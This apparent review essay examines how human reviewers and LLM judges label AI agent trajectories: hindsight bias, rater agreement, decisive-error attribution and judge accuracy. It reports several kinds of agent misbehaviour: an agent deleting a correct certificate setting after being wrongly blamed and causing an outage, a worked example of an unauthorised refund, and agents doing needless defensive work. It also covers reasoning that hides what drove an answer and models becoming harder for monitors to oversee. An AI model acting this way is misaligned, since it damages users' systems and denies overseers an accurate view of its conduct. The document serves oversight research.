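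Reviewers can easily ask the second question too narrowly. Step 5 of the kettle run used the right tool, amount and card, so a reviewer who checked only the arguments would pass it.

Dubois and colleagues list signs of trouble that fit these questions. An agent may cite a source that doesn't exist, write a plan and then do something else, call the wrong tool, read only the first line of a longer error message, or repeat the same failed call. Other signs suggest a problem outside the agent, such as a missing software package, a truncated tool result or an instruction with two reasonable meanings. A reviewer should label these separately so that problems in the environment aren't counted as the agent's errors.

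Finding that an agent got one step right tells a reviewer little about the next step. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested what agents do when somebody wrongly blames their finished work for a later fault. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting, which was correct. The agent found that no replacement certificate was available and recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but it deleted the setting anyway and caused an outage. A reviewer who read the agent's sound analysis and skimmed the command after it would have missed the failure. The worst of the 14 models tested damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs, and the stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported the work.

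Not every step needs all four questions. The last one matters most for steps that change something, and a reviewer can start with those and work outward. Missing steps need a separate question, because omissions were the most common failure in the clinical audit. At each point where the policy requires something, such as a confirmation or an identity check, the reviewer has to ask whether it has happened yet.

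Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked different questions because they were measuring progress. Their annotators marked which subgoal each step aimed at, whether the subgoal was feasible and, if so, whether the step advanced it and completed it. These labels show how far an agent got before failing, but they wouldn't reveal that a refund was unauthorised, because the refund would still advance and complete its subgoal.

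### Judging a step by what was known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened than it was beforehand. Suppose one reviewer reads a kettle run in which the customer complains that they wanted a new kettle, and another reads the run that ended with "Thanks, that's fine". The first will be tempted to call step 5 a serious mistake and the second to overlook it. But the agent issued the refund before the customer replied in either run, so both reviewers should give the step the same label.

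Reviewers should judge each step by what was known at that point, meaning the instructions, messages and tool results that came before it. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent is looking for an option in a menu with many unopened submenus, and an achievable goal may look impossible until the agent opens the right one. A reviewer who has seen where the option was should not mark every earlier guess as an error. Failing to look up easily available information is still an error, for example when the agent could have read the policy with one lookup but acted without doing so.

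To apply the rule, a reviewer has to establish what the agent had seen. The annotators for *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, recorded separately whether the agent had encountered the decisive fact. This makes later disagreements much easier to settle, because both sides can check the log instead of debating what the agent ought to have known.

Hiding a trajectory's ending from reviewers also helps, and the clinical audit partly did this. The students who labelled *LongRCA Bench* saw the whole history and the evaluator's verdict, so hindsight may have influenced their labels.

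Hiding the ending also has a drawback, because some errors become visible only later. A reviewer may not notice that the agent opened the wrong account until the real customer complains. A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to read the run in order with the outcome hidden, save those labels, and then read it again knowing how it ended. The reviewer can add newly found errors on the second reading, but should have to point to something the agent could have known at the time before making an earlier label harsher.

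### Independent labels and how to settle them

At least two people should label each trajectory without seeing each other's work. Dubois and colleagues also recommend hiding the scanner's output and the result the researchers expect, and they advise researchers who label their own data to shuffle the order. They don't mention hiding which agent produced the run, but Chen and colleagues did this. It seems an easy precaution, because a reviewer who knows that a run came from an expensive new model may give a strange step the benefit of the doubt. Hiding the name may not be enough, because people who read many logs probably learn to recognise a model's style.

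Wang, Zhang and colleagues first had an experienced reviewer read an annotator's finished labels and suggest changes. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the reviewers were good at pinpointing particular faults but struggled to give comprehensive feedback. In the revised procedure, the reviewer had to label the whole task before seeing the annotator's answers, and the software then highlighted the differences. The annotators were not allowed to use language models.

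Other teams show reviewers a model's opinion first. The annotators for *Counsel* saw the LLM judge's flagged errors beside the trajectory and decided whether each flag was justified. This is a reasonable way to count false alarms, but it gives reviewers little reason to look for errors the judge missed. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for trajectories containing more than 63,000 steps, and two people then read each full trajectory and finalised every label. The team thought labelling by hand alone would cost too much. The two annotators agreed closely, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both had started from Claude's draft, which may account for some of their agreement.

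*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) goes furthest in guarding against this, although its human labelling had been prepared but not yet carried out. Two annotators would receive complete logs without model suggestions and list every action and its visible result before assigning labels. They would cover all of the agent's events, because a reviewer who checks only what at least one model has flagged cannot find what every model missed.

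An agent's explanation of its work can also bias a reviewer. In an analysis described in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that reviewers tend to accept the intent stated in the explanations coding agents submit with their work. It is therefore better to read the agent's closing summary last and check it like any other claim.

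Reviewers should record the evidence for each label so that another person can check it quickly. The two experts for *ParanoiaEval* recorded the label, the actions that led to it, where in the log the evidence was and a short reason. Dubois and colleagues ask scanners for similar citations, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. People make this mistake too, especially when they write up a long log from memory. In the kettle run, a good entry would record that the agent issued a refund at step 5, that the policy text in step 4 required the customer to say yes first, and that the customer sent no such message between those steps.

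The team computes agreement between the two sets of labels before anyone discusses the cases, because discussion will raise it. To settle their differences, the *ParanoiaEval* experts reviewed the log together and talked until they agreed. This is quick, but one person may give way only because the other is more confident. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, a third person would decide, sorting disagreements by whether someone missed an action, added one without support or chose the wrong label, and could leave a case unresolved. Both original sets of labels would stay on file. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tested whether agents notice and respond to risks, had three people label each sample and also kept their individual labels alongside the final ones.

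Research teams often delete cases they can't settle. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples, four because the scenario had no clear user request and four because more than one label was defensible. *LongRCA Bench* excluded 60 of 1,200 trajectories for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. Deleting such cases is fair when building a test, but it makes the labeling look easier than it was. A company reviewing real refunds has to settle ambiguous cases too, because the customer needs an answer. Repeated similar disputes usually mean that the rubric or the policy needs rewriting.

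### The decisive-error test

After a failed run, the people who maintain the agent want to know which step to fix. The usual approach is to look for the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a trajectory $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the trajectory that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step $t$ instead of making a mistake there. For a failed run, the decisive error is

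$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}$$

where $t$ ranges over the steps at which the agent made a mistake. The log contains $\tau$ but not $\tau^{(t)}$, so a reviewer who names a decisive error from the log alone is guessing what would have happened.

More than one step can pass the test. Suppose the kettle customer wanted a replacement, and the agent misread the policy at step 4 as forbidding replacements before skipping the confirmation at step 5. If the agent had read the policy correctly, it might have offered a new kettle, and if it had asked for confirmation, the customer could have objected in time, so either correction might have made the run succeed. The formula selects step 4 because it comes first, but a manager would probably worry more about an agent that moves money without asking.

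Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DoVer* that this problem is common. They reviewed part of Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, in which several annotators had reconciled their differences and named one agent and one step as responsible for each failure. Of the 29 cases based on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, they considered the official label uncertain in 14. They gave three reasons, and some cases had more than one.

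- In nine cases, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own mistake. One run contained four attempts. The agents tried to find a page by scrolling in one and by using a calendar in another, and there was no good reason to blame only one of the four.
- In five cases, two agents shared the fault. A coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
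- In seven cases, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the step the annotators had named.

The uncertain labels also affected the scores of models that tried to find the responsible step. GPT-5 matched the official label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-4o matched it in 44% and 24%. The groups are small, and Ma and colleagues' own reading of the cases is another human judgment, but gaps this large suggest that low scores on this task are partly due to the labels.

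DoVer tests a suspected error by changing it and rerunning the agents. It divides a failed run into attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, and edits the instruction or plan at that point. It keeps everything before the edit and runs the agents again from there. Success on the task supports the suspicion, while another failure refutes it if the agents followed the edit faithfully. With one multi-agent system, this turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspicions and left the rest unsettled.

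A rerun can succeed by luck, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. If the agent would have succeeded 30% of the time from the same point without the edit, one success after the edit is weak evidence that the edit helped, but three successes in three reruns would happen by chance only 2.7% of the time ($0.3^3$). A rerun also needs a copy of the environment, and nobody can repeat a conversation with a real customer under the same conditions.

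A person reading logs can treat each attribution of failure as a hypothesis. They can list every step whose correction would plausibly have saved the run and say which one they would fix first. The annotation scheme in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) similarly records a primary cause and, where appropriate, the chain of steps that led to the failure. Reviewers often disagree about the exact step, so a list may also represent the uncertainty better than a single answer.

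### What the record cannot show

The reasoning is often the least complete part of a trajectory, because some of it may never reach the reviewer, even though it looks like the most direct evidence of why the agent acted. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers offer, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries of their reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. A reviewer should know which version is in the log, because a summary is another model's account of the reasoning.

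Even the full text of a trajectory can leave out what drove an action. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat, since later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. Still, a reviewer would often not have found the real reason for an answer stated in the text.

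Plausible reasoning can also make a grader miss more violations. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The number of cases and the cause of the difference are unknown, and the grader was a model, so people might respond differently. In other experiments, reasoning helped a monitor catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, recommends that developers read models' reasoning as one safeguard among several, and accepts that some misbehaviour will go undetected.

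Written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard for reviewers. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are eroding, partly because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute's tests found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the trend to better basic training, and its researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. An agent that can do this much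 reasoning without writing it down could choose a refund amount or a file to delete without leaving any explanation for a reviewer to check.

Reviewers should therefore treat an agent's written reasoning as a source of leads. If the agent writes that it will guess an answer or avoid a check, that is a strong reason to look closely at what it did next. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence, so the reviewer still has to check the tool calls, their raw results and the state they left behind. It probably helps to judge the actions before reading the reasoning, for the same reason that the agent's closing summary should be read last.

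To measure damage, Mao and colleagues ignored the agent's account of its work and ran a fixed set of events against the final state. In the certificate case, these were 60 attempts to connect securely to the website, which all succeeded with the original setting and all failed after the agent removed it. A reviewer of the kettle run could similarly check the payment provider's record, because "Success" in step 5 is only the refund tool's report. The reviewer needs the state as it was just after the step, since an employee may have corrected the order by the time anyone reads the log. The software around the agent should therefore save a copy of the affected records after every action that changes them.

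## How far human reviewers agree with one another

Two people who follow the same procedure on the same run will still label parts of it differently, and how often they differ depends mostly on what they are asked to judge. The clinical annotators, for example, agreed much better on diagnoses than on harm. Similarly, in studies of other agents, reviewers agreed most on whether a run succeeded, less on what went wrong, and least on which step was responsible.

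### Whether the run succeeded

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected labels for 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. Nine graduate students could watch a video of each run and step through its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two to four of them independently marked each run as a success or a failure, then discussed any disagreements. On average, two annotators gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time. About 53% of the runs were successes, so chance agreement was close to 0.50 and kappa would be roughly 0.77.

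Agreement was sometimes higher for agents that work across several desktop programs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked each rubric item as pass or fail, and a second annotator independently labelled 30% of the runs of three agents. Annotators agreed on whether the task was fully completed in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of cases, with kappas of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86. The agent with the highest percentage did not have the highest kappa because most of its runs received the same verdict, so chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement.

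Agreement falls when reviewers also have to name the problem. Two people labelled 185 runs for *LocalLSTC* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces from the user's own machine. Their kappa was 0.751 on whether a run had any problem. For particular problems, it ranged from 0.792 for getting stuck in a loop to 0.472 for the catch-all "other". They chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2% of the runs.

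In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators decided which of 17 error codes applied to each of 42 runs and agreed on 86.8% of the decisions. That is nearly the same as for the phone agents, but the kappa was only 0.472, because most codes did not apply to most runs. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe runs. Their answers matched the benchmark's audited labels for where the risk came from in 82% to 86% of runs, but matched the labels for how the agent had failed in only 60% to 72%.

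### Four questions about one conversation

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, asked reviewers several questions about the same transcripts, which makes it easier to isolate how the question affects agreement. They gave two AI agents different halves of a puzzle, such as a street map on which only one agent could see the walls, and the agents exchanged messages to solve it. An LLM judge then labelled each conversation on four stages where such cooperation tends to break down.

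To check the judge, four experts independently labelled 100 conversations, half of them successful. They did not know the model's identity, its score or the judge's decisions. They shared a guideline with definitions of each stage, borderline cases, worked examples and a reminder to judge the stages separately.

| Question about the conversation | Four experts (Fleiss' kappa) | Lowest and highest pair of experts (Cohen's kappa) | Judge and expert majority (Cohen's kappa) |
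|---|---|---|---|
| Can every claim be traced to information that an agent had? | 0.398 | 0.306–0.494 | 0.707 |
| Did an agent ask its partner for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.467–0.772 | 0.668 |
| Did the agents write out their combined facts before deciding? | 0.694 | 0.608–0.832 | 0.725 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before the conversation ended? | 0.567 | 0.368–0.696 | 0.508 |

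The experts agreed least on whether an agent had made something up, a question Sun and colleagues call "threshold-sensitive". In one of their examples, an agent listed the walls on its map but swapped rows and columns, so it put six walls in places where its map had none. One reviewer could call those walls fabricated, another could call them a clumsy conversion of real ones, and a reviewer who didn't check the coordinates would notice nothing. A request to the partner is much easier to verify because the reviewer can point to the sentence.

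The judge agreed with the majority of experts on fabricated claims much better than the experts agreed with one another. Sun and colleagues suggest that voting evens out differences in individual strictness. A simple model supports this. Suppose half the conversations contain a fabrication, and each expert is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The kappa between two experts is then

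$$\kappa = (2p-1)^2$$

A kappa of 0.398 implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such experts would be right about 91% of the time, and a fourth expert's kappa against that majority would be about 0.52. The judge's kappa of 0.707 is well above that. On whether the receiving agent had reworked the answer, the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.69 for a single expert. The judge's kappa was 0.508, so it was probably worse than a single expert on that question.

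### Which step was responsible

Locating the decisive error is harder still. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset whose labels Ma and colleagues later questioned. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts on AI agents divided the logs equally and, for each one, named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They marked the labels they were unsure of and discussed them until all three agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Each expert then checked another's work, and they relabelled cases where they found a problem.

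The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the logs and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. When they voted on one another's unsure cases, they disagreed on some. Only one expert read each log in the first round, so this procedure can't be used to measure how often two experts would independently name the same step. The only check on the labels they were confident about came from a colleague who could already see the first expert's label.

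The guideline also departed from the formal definition of a decisive error. Annotators had to choose the agent with the most serious mistake and then mark that agent's first mistake. If a planning agent made a small but fatal error at step 3 and a browsing agent made a glaring one at step 10, annotators following the guideline could mark step 10, although the definition gives step 3. They also had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. That may explain the official label in one case that Ma and colleagues re-examined, which places the error at step 4. They saw no obvious error there, and found that a content filter had caused a model call to fail at step 24.

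Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, used a similar three-round procedure for 220 failed runs, with three annotators who had at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. Before any discussion, the annotators' agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Alpha can be calculated only from runs that at least two people labelled, but the annotators divided the runs evenly, and the paper does not state how many runs had more than one label.

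Agreement was much lower in *LongRCA Bench*, whose runs average 156 recorded steps. More than one student independently labelled 294 of the runs, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two students named the same role in 66.1% of the pairs and the same step in 40.3%. Random picks from 156 steps would match less than 1% of the time, but the step agreement is still low for labels meant as an answer key.

Counting answers up to five steps apart as agreement raised the rate only to 50.3%, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. When the students disagreed, they were usually blaming different mistakes rather than placing the start of the same mistake a few steps apart, so a rule about where a mistake begins would settle few of these disputes.

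### Why careful reviewers disagree

Some failures have several plausible causes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited three experts through interviews and trial annotations and had each read 289 logs. The experts independently decided whether each step had contributed to the failure, and for those they marked, they wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it a little under half the time.

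In and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate. An analyst who expects the agents to search the web first will see a mistake if they write code first, while another analyst will accept it. The percentages can't show how much of the disagreement is legitimate, because a step that only one expert marked may contain a real mistake that the other two missed. GPT-5.1 also contradicted itself when they ran it repeatedly on the same logs. They take this as further evidence of multiple valid perspectives, but random variation is a simpler explanation for one model with one prompt. Their finding that different models disagreed more than repeated runs of the same model fits their view better. The experts' written reasons are probably more useful than the counts, because someone else can use them to check whether a step marked by only one expert contains a real mistake.

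Reviewers may also define responsibility differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under Who&When's formula, the invention is the decisive error because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame the checker because the run was recoverable until the checker failed. Both rules are reasonable, and reviewers are likely to disagree if their team hasn't chosen between them.

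In other cases the log lacks the evidence needed to assign blame. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full instructions and context it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21% of its cases. In one case, rerunning the system to recover the missing inputs largely resolved the ambiguity.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), an interview study, distinguishes two labelling problems that need different remedies. "Ambiguity" means that the instructions don't settle the label, which better instructions can fix. "Impossibility" means that the data don't contain the answer, so the team has to recover the missing data or drop the case. The interviewees also described plain errors, which they attributed to fatigue and to shortcuts such as labelling from keywords without reading closely.

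### What raises agreement

Reviewers agree more when they are asked narrower questions. The *Counsel* annotators, who only had to confirm or reject an LLM judge's flags, reached an alpha of about 0.78 on the runs that all three labelled. Some of that agreement probably arose because the flags directed everyone to the same places. Even step-by-step labels can be consistent if the question is specific enough, as the high kappas for OSWorld-Pro's subgoal labels suggest.

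Training on shared cases also appears to improve agreement. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified the causes of language models' wrong answers. Before discussing the categories, they agreed on 50.0% of 16 mathematics cases and 71.4% of 21 instruction-following cases. Afterward they agreed on 88.2% of cases for one set of categories and 83.3% for another. The samples are small and the cases are not agent runs, so the size of the gain may not carry over to them. If the annotators relabelled cases they had already discussed, some of the improvement comes from memory.

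Teams need a second independent label to measure how consistent their reviewers are, though it doesn't make the reviewers more consistent. With a third, they can easily settle two-to-one splits by majority vote, but someone still has to decide the ties. In the final *AURA-Eval* set, the annotators were unanimous on 165 items, split two to one on 67 and tied on 11.

Voting works less well when three reviewers must pick one step out of dozens, because each may pick a different one. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also used three annotators, and their kappa for the decisive step was 0.91 on runs from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. On a set of longer runs with more code, kappa was 0.674, but that figure overstates how reliable the labelling was, because it covers only the 86 runs on which at least two annotators agreed.

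Adjudication produces a usable label for the remaining disputes. In *LongRCA Bench*, two students named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and two experts then settled the disagreements by going back to the tasks, histories and written reasons. This probably improved the final labels. For a company that plans to have one person read each trajectory, though, the 40.3% figure is more relevant, because no adjudicator will check that person's labels.

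The same caution applies to consensus labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues reached unanimous labels for every run, but they continued discussion until everyone agreed, so the procedure would have ended in unanimity however poor the first labels were. A better test is whether a second group, starting afresh, reaches the same labels. The re-examination of Who&When came close to such a test and cast doubt on about half of the labels it covered.

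### Agreement and accuracy

In the simple model above, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that each reviewer was right 90% of the time, but only if their mistakes were independent. If the kettle shop's rubric left out the customer's consent, two conscientious reviewers would agree perfectly in every run that lacked it, because both would wrongly pass step 5. Neither a third reviewer using the same rubric nor a vote would correct the error.

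Reviewers can also share mistakes for less obvious reasons. The students who labelled *LongRCA Bench* navigated each run using summaries written by a DeepSeek model. The summaries did not suggest a cause, and every label had to cite the original record, but if a summary left out an important step, every student who relied on it was more likely to miss that step. Training can have a similar effect, because reviewers who train together may all learn to miss the same things as their trainer.

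Measuring accuracy requires cases where the answer is known independently of the reviewers. *ReCast* (2026), a study of automated methods for finding responsible steps, uses a dataset of such cases called Who&When Pro. Its creators inserted a controlled error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed because of it. Since they know which step caused each failure, they could measure how often human reviewers find it. The dataset has 12,326 failed runs, but they average only 7.5 steps according to *LongRCA Bench*, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A good score on these runs would therefore be weak evidence of how well a reviewer performs on a run of 150 steps.

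## Human reviewers compared with automated graders

To compare people with an LLM judge, researchers need a set of right answers, and for agent runs those are nearly always labels that people wrote, which favors people. If the kettle shop's reviewers had all missed the breach in step 5, an LLM judge that flagged it would be marked wrong for raising a false alarm. A judge that scores below people on human labels may therefore be less accurate than they are, or it may only disagree with them.

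The size of the gap also depends on the question. LLM judges come close to people at telling whether a run succeeded and which part of a task the agent was working on. They do much worse at telling whether a step was useful or why a step was wrong.

### Step labels on desktop tasks

The most detailed comparison comes from OSWorld-Pro, the test of agents that operate desktop computers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 67,264 labels on 305 tasks. Each task has an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order. A DeepSeek model split the tasks into subgoals, and people corrected the lists. The 25 annotators and reviewers worked in pairs, and for every step both members independently answered the first four questions in the table below.

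The LLM judges did the same task, receiving each entire run in a single request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors on requests of that size, so the comparison covers only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The table gives macro-F1 against the annotators' labels, except in the last row. The human column is based on the labels reviewers gave before they saw the annotator's. Sol is the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the cheapest, and both ran at their highest reasoning setting.

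| Question | Human reviewers | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step aim at? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Subgoals with the right final status (%) | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |

Sol nearly matched people on the subgoal and completion but trailed them by 30 points on feasibility and 19 points on progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored each answer only where the answers it depended on were right, so earlier mistakes did not cause these gaps.

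Sol's problem with feasibility was that it rarely called anything infeasible. The annotators gave that label to 15.3% of steps and Sol to 5.1%, so Sol could have found a third of them at best. The macro-F1 suggests that it found fewer. If $x$ is the percentage of steps that both marked infeasible, and the score and the percentages cover roughly the same steps, then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2x}{15.3+5.1}+\frac{2(79.6+x)}{84.7+94.9}\right)=0.619$$

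which gives $x \approx 3.2$. Sol therefore caught about one in five of the steps that people marked infeasible, and more than a third of its own infeasible labels were wrong. The same calculation for a human reviewer who used the label as often as the annotators did gives about 86%. More reasoning did not help. With reasoning switched off, Sol marked 9.7% of steps infeasible and scored 67.5.

This weakness matters because an agent searching for something that doesn't exist should stop and tell the user. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 spent 9.5. A judge that labels the goal feasible would describe Sonnet 5's steps as an unlucky attempt at a reasonable task.

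Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than the other questions. People found them harder, with kappas of 0.847 and 0.869, compared with 0.987 for the subgoal and 0.940 for completion. But if subjectivity were the main cause, the human scores would have dropped much further. The annotators had also trained on Linux and passed a test in it, so they may have known which menus lead nowhere, though nobody tested this.

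Two caveats apply to this result. Annotators could revise their labels after the reviewer's feedback, so if the answer key contains the revised labels, the human column partly measures how well reviewers agree with their own suggestions. The judge's mistakes on single steps also mostly disappear from the totals, because a subgoal counts as complete if any step completed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then used Sol to score 14 agents, which seems reasonable for measuring how far each agent got, but it would not be reasonable to use it to find the steps where an agent wasted effort.

 

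### Whether a run succeeded

Human reviewers have a small advantage over automated graders when judging whether a whole run passed or failed. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested six judge designs with five language models on their 931 phone runs. The best of the 30 combinations matched the annotators' final labels on 90.9% of runs, while two annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time.

These figures don't show that the judge is more accurate than the annotators, because they measure different things. When two annotators disagree, at least one is wrong, so their agreement rate understates how often each is right. If their mistakes are independent, each annotator is right about 94% of the time, roughly three points better than the best judge. Wang, Gu and colleagues also chose the best combination using the same runs they scored it on, and the median combination reached only about 84%.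 But any mistakes the annotators shared are in the final labels, so a judge that gets those cases right is marked wrong. A strong judge is probably about as good as one careful graduate student on this question, and an ordinary judge is clearly worse.

Elaborate designs did not reliably improve accuracy. A plain prompt with 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run performed best overall, and with every model it was either the best design or within 1.2 points of it. The choice of model mattered more, changing a given design's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. Across the 30 combinations of model and design, the choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24.

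A judge's errors can do more harm when developers train an agent on its verdicts. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained the same small agent on AndroidWorld, a test with a rule-based checker for each task. The agent's best success rate on the easy tasks was 54.6% when the checker provided the reward and 45.4% when GPT-5-mini did, although GPT-5-mini was only 2.4 points less accurate than the checker. The checker also scored the final test, which gave the agent trained with it some advantage.

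*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar level of agreement on iPhone tasks. Its 26 apps are built around the messages, bank records and travel plans of one fictional person. A judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, read each complete run and passed or failed it. People graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge agreed with them on 89%, for a kappa of 0.77, about the same as between two people on the phone runs. But only one person graded each iPhone run, so the study did not measure how often people agree with each other on these tasks.

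The judge agreed less with people when grading other agents. The kappa was 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. With so few runs, the 95% interval around 0.49 is roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The drop could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to recheck a judge after changing the agent.

Using a larger model did not improve grading either. Jang and colleagues had five other models grade the 128 runs, and the full-size GPT-5.4 came last, with a kappa of 0.51. It failed 27 runs that people had passed and passed only one that they had failed. A company that used it to choose runs for human review would get many false alarms, and one that used it to measure success would badly underestimate its agent's success rate.

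Jang and colleagues also tried a judge that looked at each screenshot separately and counted a requirement as met if any step seemed to meet it. Its kappa was 0.61, and it wrongly passed 188 requirements, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole run. Under the step-by-step method, an agent that booked a table and then accidentally cancelled it would still get credit for the booking. This is some evidence for reading complete runs, even when a model does the grading.

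### Finding an error and explaining it

A developer who wants to repair an agent needs to know more than whether it passed or failed. *Counsel* records how often LLM judges found a real error and how often they explained it correctly. Three open-weight judges read runs from τ-bench and from DA-Code, a test of data-science agents, one step at a time. People then decided whether each error the judges flagged had the right location and explanation, only the right location, or neither.

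| Judge | Flags | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |

The headline figures for the strongest judge are slightly higher, at about 88% for the place of the error and 65% for the reason. On either set of figures, when a good judge identified a real error, its explanation was inadequate roughly three times in ten. This is a serious fault, since feedback in the clinical replay worked because of the explanation. Suppose a judge flagged step 5 of the kettle run on the grounds that £38 was the wrong amount. The developer would add a check on refund amounts, and the agent would still issue refunds without asking.

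A high share of Qwen3's flags were correct, but it missed at least 146 errors. It correctly located 216, while GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning correctly located 362 in the same runs. The data don't include errors that none of the three judges flagged.

*Counsel* is weaker evidence about human reviewers than it may seem. The annotators saw the whole run, while the judges saw only the steps up to the one they were grading. The annotators also reviewed only what the judges had flagged. The data therefore show that people with more information reject many of the judges' explanations, but not that people would have found more errors than the judges.

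### Judgements with no outcome to check

No database or test can settle judgements of quality or promise. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

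The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The interval around the model's score, about ten points either way, excludes 77% but extends down to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so doing well on those tests does not seem to carry over to this kind of judgement.

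Before discussion, however, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53%, barely above chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. It reached 77% once Baig and colleagues had also dropped pairs with scores less than two points apart and limited how often each proposal appeared. The test therefore compares models with people on the pairs that people had discussed and were most confident about. On a random pair of proposals, a researcher working alone might do little or no better than the models.

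The time spent on each judgment may also matter. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used few tokens and had no web search. Both the raters and the models may therefore have judged the proposals without much consideration.

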